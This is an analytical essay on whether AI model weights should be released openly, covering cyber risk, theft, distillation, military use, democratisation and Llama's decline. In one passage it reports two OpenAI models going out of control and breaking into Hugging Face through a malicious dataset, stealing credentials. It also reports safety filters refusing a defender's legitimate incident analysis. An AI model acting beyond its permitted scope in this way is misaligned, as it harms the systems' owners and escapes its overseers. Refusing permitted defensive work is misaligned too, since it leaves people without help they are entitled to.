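AISI describes this gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. In December 2026, AISI indicated what defenders should prepare for. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

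AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one with comparable skill would appear in the first half of 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI said its July comparison could not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps in closed ones.

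Kapoor and colleagues' finding in early 2024 that open weights add little risk of cyber attacks is therefore out of date. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, and it may now be changing.

### Ten thousand systems to patch

The balance-of-power argument assumes that whoever has more computing power can stop whoever has less. An invented example shows why this may fail even if defenders have an enormous advantage. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run the same vulnerable program, and that each of them installs the correction in time with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open to attack is

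1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

If 10,000 organisations each have an independent 0.999 chance of fixing a flaw, ten will on average leave it open. More computing power can help only by raising that chance, which would have to reach about 0.99993 to reduce the probability of at least one gap to one half. A powerful model can find the flaw and write the correction, but somebody still has to install it, which may mean shutting down a hospital's equipment for a night or replacing a device whose manufacturer no longer supports it.

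The example makes the defenders' position look worse than it usually is. An attacker has to find one of the ten vulnerable systems, and may then meet further layers of defence. If the damage grows roughly with the number of vulnerable systems, leaving only ten of 10,000 vulnerable is an excellent result, and the large institutions that wrote the fix have done what Zuckerberg expected of them. His argument is reasonable for ordinary crime, but much weaker where one successful break-in would be a disaster.

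The time available for patching matters at least as much as the final success rate. Suppose instead, again as an illustration, that defenders use a new closed model to find the flaw in 10,000 systems and then fix half of the remaining ones every month. Attackers who wait four months for an open model of the same strength will find 625 systems still open, and those who wait seven months will find about 78. If the open model is the best in the world, as Zuckerberg hoped Llama would be, attackers will find all 10,000 open, because defenders will have had none of the preparation time that AISI wants them to use.

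That head start helps only organisations that can get and use the closed models. The best reply in favour of open release is that small companies, hospitals and volunteer programmers have most of the unpatched systems and may not have access to those models. If they can run a capable model themselves, they can look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the 0.999 might rise.

Repairing so many systems takes people as well as models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in October after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October". He thought the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise and that more people and money were going into repairs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency responders were strained. Lambert took this strain as a sign that the system was working, but he expected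 the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of the download site Hugging Face. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff did not know whose model was behind the attack. The following week, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, which had gone out of control (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

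Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

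This is good evidence for part of the reply, because a defender needed a capable model that nobody else could switch off, and only an open one was available in time. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that "Defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers, and that open source was the fastest way to give them to everyone. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but the blocked requests were a real problem.

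The case gives less support to the claim that open models have to lead. GLM-5.2 was months behind the closed frontier and was still good enough for the work. Hugging Face used it to analyse a break-in that had already happened, which is easier than preventing one. Hugging Face is also an AI company with plenty of hardware and expertise. In the comments under its disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be any use to people without a server full of expensive chips.

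Closed-model companies could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other organisations to have their own model ready before an incident. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further and argued that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. He cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) traced that figure to a single developer who had used the model.

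### Why biology is different

Software defenders can copy a fix to every affected machine within hours, at almost no cost. For a new disease, the equivalent is a vaccine or drug, which people have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver to each patient. AI may speed up the design, but even a government with a thousand times an attacker's computing power still has to run clinical trials and build factories. Failing to protect ten out of 10,000 organisations from cyberattacks may be tolerable, but a single release of a dangerous, contagious virus could spread to people everywhere.

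But a biological attack is harder to carry out because it takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that novices lack the skill even with good models. Defenders can also intervene at points that don't involve AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders, whichever model a customer consulted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such screening among the measures that make societies more resilient, but describes these measures in general as uneven and largely untested.

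Because the defence is so slow, it makes sense to keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of open models. People who hold the weights can remove safeguards added later, so recent research has tried to prevent models from learning this knowledge, an approach Zuckerberg suggested to Patel.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data has shown promising but mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which it protected against hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But Casper and colleagues report that a different filter, applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science.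 It does not work well for narrow topics, or for general tendencies such as willingness to answer harmful requests.

Other researchers are developing training methods that make a finished model harder to alter. Casper and colleagues expect these to slow an attacker down at most, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer therefore needs to know what its model could do once someone has removed the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluators to test this by fine-tuning open models for harm. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

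Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. Breaking into a network takes much the same knowledge as finding the weaknesses its owner should fix, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an open problem. Removing that knowledge would also stop an open model from helping a hospital with 200 unpatched machines.

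## Would closing American models keep them from China?

A criminal gang has little chance of stealing a closed model's weights, but a state with a large intelligence service might succeed. Zuckerberg assumed that China would, in which case closing models would keep them only from start-ups, universities and allied countries.

Release gives China the model for certain, on the first day and at no cost. Theft may fail, and it takes time, money and skilled people. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that China will have an equally good model of its own in T months, that its spies steal the weights before then with probability p, and that a successful theft takes D months. If the developer keeps the model closed, China goes without it for an average of

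(1 − p)T + pD months.

If the developer releases the model, China doesn't have to wait. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so six months is a reasonable value for T, the time China would need to match the model without stealing it. If spies have a 50% chance of success and need three months, closing the model delays China by 4.5 months on average. If they are 90% likely to succeed, the average delay is 3.3 months. It falls to about nine days if they are 99% likely to succeed and need only a week.

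So the argument works if theft is nearly certain and quick, or if a few months' delay matters very little. Zuckerberg could not easily claim that the delay matters little, since he had told Bloomberg that a lead of some months could compound.

He also overstated what everyone else would lose. Start-ups and universities could still use a closed model through its API. A developer could also publish the weights six months late, when China would have something similar anyway. Waiting would hurt start-ups, but much less than never getting the weights.

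### What fits on a thumb drive

Zuckerberg's remark about the thumb drive is easy to check for the largest Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes.

Anyone can buy a one-terabyte thumb drive, which holds about 1,000 gigabytes, so Zuckerberg was right that his own model would fit on one. At one byte per weight, it would take up only 405 gigabytes. Some closed models are probably larger. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that GPT-4 takes up terabytes, which would still fit on a portable hard drive.

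But the size of the file is a poor guide to how hard it is to steal. A thief has to reach a computer that holds the weights, get permission to read them, and copy them without setting off an alarm. At 200 megabytes a second, copying 810 gigabytes takes a little over an hour. If the developer's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than nine days. An ordinary written answer is a few kilobytes, so such a limit might leave many customers unaffected.

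RAND recommended such limits for protection against the leading state hackers, and treated the large size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender. Some of the experts it consulted thought the limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would not stop a thief and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

### How hard would theft be?

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and people from US national security agencies, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. Some involve hacking, but a thief could also bribe an employee, get an agent hired or compromise a supplier. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

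RAND then described five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, the kind that leading countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 should stop the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND judged that no company could yet reach it.

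RAND's report supports much of what Zuckerberg said about security. It assumed that an average technology company was at security level 1, and it quoted a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If China had made stealing one American model a top priority in 2024, the developer could not have counted on preventing the theft.

However, the study does not show that theft was nearly certain. Leading AI companies can protect themselves better than the average technology company, and RAND did not grade them individually. Its experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently, and to get each new model, they would have to break in again or stay inside the company's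 network unnoticed. RAND warned that most intrusions by advanced hackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

Few thefts of AI models are publicly known. RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, or arguably two. It cited Meta's first LLaMA, which leaked without anyone having to steal it from Meta's servers, and a model from the French company Mistral. Other thefts may well have happened since without becoming public, because the victims might not know or might not disclose them.

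The evidence of attempted theft is better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Chinese hackers have targeted proprietary AI models and research. Google found in September 2026 that they had targeted AI companies and also organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media. The security company Proofpoint found that a group aligned with China had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These reports confirm that China wants the technology, but they don't show that it has obtained the weights of a leading model.

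Weights are also easier to protect than the methods for making them. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in documents, code, conversations and researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these methods. It found that employees could give them away in casual conversation or at a conference, and concluded that the strongest protection might require government help.

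That finding counts against the idea that closing a model would protect everything valuable about it. But it gives little support for releasing the weights, because anyone who gets them can also work out some of the methods behind them. If poor security is the problem, a company can improve it. Publishing the weights saves the expense of securing them, but only because there is no longer anything in them to protect.

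### Copying a model through its API

China can get some of a closed model's abilities without breaking in, by distilling it: training another model on answers collected through the API. This is a stronger reply to those who want closed models than the argument that a model could be stolen on a thumb drive, because a company can't sell a model's answers without showing them to customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, but it alleged that the three companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some 13 million of them by MiniMax alone. They bought access from resellers who spread the questions over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released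 a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its questions to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic has an interest in this story because it competes with the three companies, and it used the case to defend American limits on chip exports, which it supports. But Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a similar warning in September 2026. The agencies accused six China-based companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

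Distillation is still a poor substitute for having the weights. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would provide 16 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. That many answers can teach an existing model useful skills, but they do not reproduce all of Claude. Anthropic reported that the companies concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The seller can also look for signs of distillation and block it, although Anthropic's account suggests that this is difficult.

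Even after all this copying, Chinese companies were still about six months behind American ones in late 2026. If they had obtained the weights of each leading American model within weeks, the gap would probably have been smaller. This is fairly good evidence that closing models has kept something from these companies, but weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which could secretly use a stolen model without passing it to companies that publish their work.

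An open American model would remove the remaining obstacles to copying, since Chinese developers could start from its weights and would have no accounts to lose. Distillation therefore reduces the benefit of closing a model, but anyone worried about distillation has even more reason to worry about releasing the weights.

### ChatBIT and the ban on military use

On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's post, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It described a paper from June of that year by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked in bodies under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research institution of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights to answer military questions. Meta had released the weights, so the researchers did not need to steal them. They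 called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering and processing intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

Reuters also found a paper on using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic systems from the air. It came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the US government links to the Chinese military. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

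It is unclear how useful any of this was. The ChatBIT researchers claimed their tool outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured capability or say whether anyone was using the tool. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau of Meta called "a drop in the ocean".

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. In a statement quoted by Meyer, the company also said the role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant because China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

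The second reply is reasonable for a small, old model, but it would be a poor defence of releasing the best model in the world, which Zuckerberg hoped Llama would become. If Chinese models really were as good as American ones, spies would have little reason to steal American models, and the United States would lose little by publishing them. That would be a simpler argument for release than the one about espionage, but it would mean that America had no lead to protect.

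The first reply shows how little Meta's licence could do. Its policy banned the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta could not take back the files and would have struggled to sue a Chinese military institute. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited ChatBIT in making the same point about enforcement. Reuters knew about the tool only because its makers had published a paper, without which Meta would probably never have found out.

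A licence works best on people who want to stay on good terms with the company or fear being sued. An American arms manufacturer has lawyers who read the terms, and it would hesitate to build a product on a model it had no right to use. Meta's ban on military use was therefore more likely to stop American contractors than Chinese military officers, which is nearly the opposite of what the US government would have wanted.

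### Exceptions for the United States and its allies

Clegg's announcement removed this problem for the American side, because the exception covered government agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He cited Scale AI, which was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer observed that this was roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

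Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested the Reuters report might have prompted the change. Meyer thought this unlikely, because Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a few days. He seems right, although the report made the announcement more useful to Meta. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, had cited the case as a reason to control AI exports, and such controls could have ended the release of Llama.

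Meta then extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (September 2025), Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He wrote that Meta would consider further countries step by step, in consultation with the US government.

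Meta's list gave certain governments permission to use Llama, but it did not control who could get the model. Chinese researchers had already used Llama for military purposes without permission. Permission still helps allies, because a defence ministry can then hire contractors and use the model openly.

Kaplan also gave good reasons for an army to want a model's weights. With them, it can run the model without sending secrets to an outside AI company, fine-tune it on classified data and put it on devices in the field. These benefits support Zuckerberg's claim that allies lose something when a model is available only through an API.

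But they don't require Meta to publish the weights for everyone. A developer can install a closed model on a government's own secure computers, and RAND listed that arrangement among the settings in which companies need to protect their weights. Each additional copy gives spies another place to steal the model from, but that is a smaller risk than letting China download it. Public release is much harder to replace for universities and small companies, which can't guard a secret model as a defence ministry can.

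### Can open release keep a lead?

In his letter, Zuckerberg hoped that an open ecosystem and close work with the government would give the United States and its allies a "sustainable first-mover advantage". But once a model is published, its makers are no longer the only ones who can use it, and he did not promise that openness would keep China out.

The United States would keep its advantage in computing power even if American companies published their models' weights. 80,000 Hours estimates that the country has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had the same weights, the United States could run many more copies and train the next model faster. But it would have the same computing advantage if American models stayed closed, and would then have the better model as well.

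A lead could also come from know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a country that stayed eight months ahead in its methods could train an equally good model with half the computing power. Meta can keep some of this lead after a release because it publishes weights without all the data and code behind them. The advantage then depends on what Meta keeps closed, which is awkward for an argument in favour of openness.

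LeCun's answer is that Americans would improve open models faster than their adversaries. This is plausible if American companies learn of the improvements first or are better at using them. But Chinese developers can read any improvements outsiders publish the day they come out, and any that outsiders keep private help one company and do much less for the ecosystem.

Working closely with the government offers a more direct advantage. Meta could give American agencies and allies a new model some months before everyone else, and they could use the time to repair their networks or adapt the model to their own work. But the model would be closed during those months, and its weights would be as valuable to China as those of any other closed model. Meta would therefore need the kind of security that Zuckerberg thought most technology companies lacked.

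## Does releasing the weights spread power more widely?

Open release might be justified even if it helps China, provided it also keeps a few American companies from controlling AI. Zuckerberg claimed in his 2024 letter that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as quoted by Fortune (2025). In an August 2026 essay, he again argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

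### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often call this aim "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people used the phrase for four different goals:

1. **Use:** more people can use AI systems.
2. **Development:** more people can help to design and build them.
3. **Profits:** more people share in the money that AI companies earn.
4. **Governance:** the people whom AI affects have a say in how others build, use and share it.

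These goals can conflict. A public might vote to restrict a dangerous model, as governments restrict some medicines, and a company that released it anyway would let more people develop AI but override the public's decision about how to govern it. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance above the other goals. They suggested that people who only mean "make available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation". Researchers can be as vague about the word as companies. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that used it and found that 59% did not explain how democratisation would happen and 75% did not give its purpose.

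There is also a democratic case for wide access that doesn't put governance first. LeCun compared AI assistants to newspapers, and democracies don't usually vote on who may own a printing press. Wide access can protect people against a majority, so it doesn't always need the majority's approval. But the newspaper comparison is weaker for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

### What downloaders gain

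A company can widen use without releasing weights, since a free hosted assistant reaches anyone with a phone and an internet connection. People can also benefit from a model they don't use themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a few licensed researchers could use while everyone got the medicines. Releasing the weights mainly gives users privacy, independence from a supplier and the freedom to adapt the model.

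Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that the auction house Christie's was running local models on Apple's Mac Studio computers, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Parekh was promoting the computers, but an auction house does have reasons to keep its clients' affairs private. Meta reports testing Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios without an outside server. The model fixed bugs in an iPhone app and searched video footage frame by frame to pick out and crop the strongest moments. A film editor could use it the same way without uploading unreleased material.

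The clearest case of independence from a supplier is Hugging Face, which turned to an open model in July 2026 because closed ones refused its requests. In PYMNTS's *Meta’s Llama 4 Models Are Bad for Rivals but Good for Enterprises*, Chintan Mota of the IT services company Wipro described a more ordinary benefit, which is that businesses could train an open model on their own data without waiting for Google or OpenAI to add a feature. He thought an affordable, "good enough" model was better than a perfect, expensive one for 80% of business uses. The figure is his opinion, but the preference is reasonable for tasks such as summarising reports.

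The evidence on small languages is weaker. LeCun's examples from India and Senegal were projects under way in 2024, so they are better evidence of demand than of results. Meta trained Llama 4 on 200 languages, but only about half had more than a billion tokens each. Fine-tuning can partly make up for the shortage of training data, but only where somebody has enough text in the language and people who can check the answers.

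There is much better evidence that outsiders adapt models in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Developers outside the top 20 later increased their share from 20% to more than half. This shift appeared even when the researchers credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

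Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, and downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The data also leave out closed models, so they can't show whether power over AI as a whole became less concentrated. But they show that many more people and organisations now make open models that others want. Some specialise in compressing or repackaging a large developer's model to run on cheaper hardware.

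### Two computers for $44,598

Muse Spark Open is free to download but not to run, because a computer must hold all 816 billion of its weights. The computer reads only 42 billion of them, about a twentieth, to calculate each token, which is why a desktop machine can run the model at a useful speed.

Even compressed to just under five bits per weight, the model takes up about 493 gigabytes. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory would not have enough left for the calculation, so Meta's set-up needs two. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) gives the price as $22,299 each, or $44,598 for two. Four machines with 256 gigabytes each would also work, at a cost of roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

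These prices partly reflect a shortage of memory chips. In March 2025, Apple sold a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio with an older processor for $9,499, so two would have cost just under $19,000. People who run their own models may avoid an AI company's price rises, but they still depend on the companies that make the hardware.

Apple does not publish how many machines it sells, but its revenue gives a rough limit. TechRadar reports that all Macs brought in $10.8 billion in the September quarter of 2026. If 100,000 customers each bought a pair of these machines, they would spend about $4.5 billion, more than 40% of that revenue. The number of people who can run Muse Spark Open at home this way is therefore probably well below 100,000. Billions of people have the phone and internet connection that a free assistant requires, so they probably outnumber those owners by more than 10,000 to one.

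The pair is also an expensive way for one person to get answers. In July 2026, Meta charged $4.25 per million output tokens for a related closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that price, $44,598 would buy about 10.5 billion tokens. Each Mac Studio can read 1.2 terabytes of memory per second, which puts a rough ceiling on its speed:

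- Data read per token: 42 billion weights × 493/816 bytes ≈ 25 gigabytes.
- Speed with both machines reading at once: 2,400 ÷ 25 ≈ 95 tokens a second.
- Time to produce 10.5 billion tokens: about three and a half years without a break.

This leaves out electricity, what an API charges for input, and the extra output a machine can produce by handling several requests together. An organisation with many users would recover the cost sooner, and Engadget suggested that the machines might be a good deal for an organisation with a large AI bill. A single user would have to care a lot about privacy or control to justify buying one.

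But most people who benefit from an open model will never own such hardware. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven companies offered it through their APIs. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, often with llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA without an expensive graphics processor. Llama.cpp can store each weight in four bits, or half a byte, so a model with 7 billion weights needs only about 3.5 gigabytes. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, only one of the ten most downloaded recent models was a Llama model, and it had about one billion weights. A model of that size reaches many more people than Muse Spark Open can, but it is far less capable.

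### Computing power, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known criticism of the claim that openness spreads power. In *Open (for Business)* (2023), they argued that people were applying the promises of open-source software to AI, which works differently. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their reason, which is that AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". A company can publish a model and still keep its advantage in computing power, data and distribution.

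Computing power is the most obvious of these. A programmer can write useful software on a laptop, but cannot train a model like Llama 3 on one. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) summarises the earlier work as finding that the companies able to train the largest models also rent out the computers that run them. A start-up that downloads Muse Spark Open from Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service may then pay the same company to run it.

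People who download a model without its training data can fine-tune it but can't repeat its training with different choices. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on Widder's work to argue that releasing weights without the data or the computing power distributes an artefact but not "the capacity to produce or contest it".

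Meta can put an assistant in front of everyone who uses Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and downloading Muse Spark Open doesn't give anyone else that audience. Even people who run models on their own machines rely on a few intermediaries. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the project's earliest months but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took a larger share. In February 2026, the core team joined Hugging Face, which also hosts the models and supplies the usual tools for converting them.

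Anyone may still copy and change llama.cpp, so Hugging Face has influence over the project but can't shut others out. Lee and colleagues accept that running models locally is a real gain, but conclude that it "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling".

The critics are right that downloading a model does not enable someone to build its successor. That also takes organisation and money. More than 1,000 volunteers in a group called BigScience built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. They took part because Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government funded it, which a release of finished weights would not have done.

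But the criticism doesn't show that closed models would spread power better. A start-up that uses a closed model also lacks its developer's computing power, data and audience, as well as the weights. Open release would be worse only if it strengthened the largest companies in some other way. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that these companies can use openness to entrench their power. For example, a company with a large advertising business could afford to give away a model that a smaller laboratory has to sell. That would help firms that build on models but reduce the number of firms that can afford to train them.

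The effect on profits is similarly mixed. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta estimated that the larger model cost 19 to 49 cents per million tokens to run, compared with $4.38 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Customers could keep much of that difference, and hosting companies and chip makers could also earn money from the model. Seger and colleagues, however, wrote about sharing profits through taxes, donations and a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away a large part of its profits if they became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. Releasing weights mostly reduces what AI companies can charge and does not share out the profits they still make.

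### Who decides what to release?

Releasing the weights changes governance least. Meta decides what goes into a model's training, which model to publish, when, and on what terms, including the commercial limits in Muse Spark Open's licence. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that a system's creators keep authority over such choices even when the system is open. In July 2026, Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 without releasing its weights, and the developers who had built on Llama had no vote in that decision.

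A decision to publish can be just as one-sided. Explaining why his company released its models, Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, objected to having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he did not address who should decide whether to release a model. Stability AI had made that decision on everyone's behalf, and no later government could reverse it.

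Meta has experimented with asking the public about other questions. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite its Community Forums and a project by Anthropic as early steps towards giving people a say. Seger and colleagues recommend the kind of process in which organisers select a group of people who represent the population, and the group questions experts before making recommendations. Meta could ask such a group whether to release a particular model, and so could Anthropic, although it keeps its models closed. The group would have real power only if the company agreed in advance to follow the group's decision.

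The best argument that open release limits a developer's power is that a company can break that kind of agreement but can't take back a download. Even if Meta closes every future model, it can't withdraw Llama 3.1 from the people who already have it or start charging them more for each answer.

An open model can also lower prices for customers who never use it. Suppose using a closed model for some task is worth $10 to a firm. Using an open model is worth $8 and costs $1 to run, so the firm would gain $7. The seller of the closed model can then charge at most $3, because at any higher price the firm would do better with the open one. Without the open model, the seller could charge up to $10.

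The protection weakens as the closed model improves. If the closed model's help becomes worth $20 to the firm and the open model stays the same, the seller can charge up to $13, and the firm may gain no more than the $7 it would get from the open model.

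## Did American open models become the world's standard?

Chinese companies have made the most capable open-weight models for most of the period since January 2025. In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg forecast that Llama models would be "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025, which did not happen. Clegg hoped that the world would build on American open models as it had built on Linux and Android. His argument is harder to judge, because it is doubtful that any set of weights can become a standard the way those systems did.

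### What made Linux and Android standards

An operating system becomes a standard when other software depends on it. Programs on Linux open files and send data by making requests in fixed forms, which Linux's maintainers try not to change in ways that would break existing programs. A bank with thousands of such programs would have to test them all, and rewrite some, before moving to another system. Every new Linux program also gives other companies a reason to choose Linux.

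Android makes companies more dependent on its developer. Many Android apps rely on Google's own services, and most users outside China get their apps from Google's store, so a phone maker needs Google's permission to offer what customers expect. Huawei lost that permission under US sanctions in 2019. It could still copy Android's free code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed. The NZ Herald compared Meta's plan for Llama to Google's position, saying that companies without their own AI would use Meta's, which would give Meta influence over much of the technology industry.

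Weights create much weaker ties. Language models take in text and return text, and many hosting companies accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its API, so a developer can often switch models by changing a name and a web address in the code. People who run models themselves use programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM, which work with many model families, and Meta lists both among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. Despite its name, llama.cpp also runs Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These programs and formats resemble Linux more than any model does, and a company doesn't gain control of them by releasing popular weights.

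Switching models still costs money. A firm that fine-tuned its old model has to fine-tune the new one too, although it can reuse its training data. Instructions refined for one model may work badly with the next, and somebody has to check the results. These costs are usually small for a heavy user. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, the Chinese start-up Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and $4 for its older K2.6. If a firm generated a billion output tokens a month and a $4 model did its work as well as a $15 one, switching would save it $11,000 a month. It would recover $20,000 spent on engineers' time in less than two months.

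American companies seem to choose models this way. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on why they came to depend on Chinese open models. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told investigators they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Choosing Kimi would have been a much bigger commitment if it had been as hard to leave as Android.

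### How Llama lost its lead

Around the time of Zuckerberg's letter, the NZ Herald reported that, by Meta's count, people and companies had downloaded Llama models 300 million times. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* describes Llama as the most prominent open model family until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

R1 was a reasoning model, which wrote out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had announced its first such model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20%. DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open-source licence with none of Llama's restrictions on large companies. It made some smaller models by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's answers, so Meta's work helped spread a Chinese competitor's capabilities.

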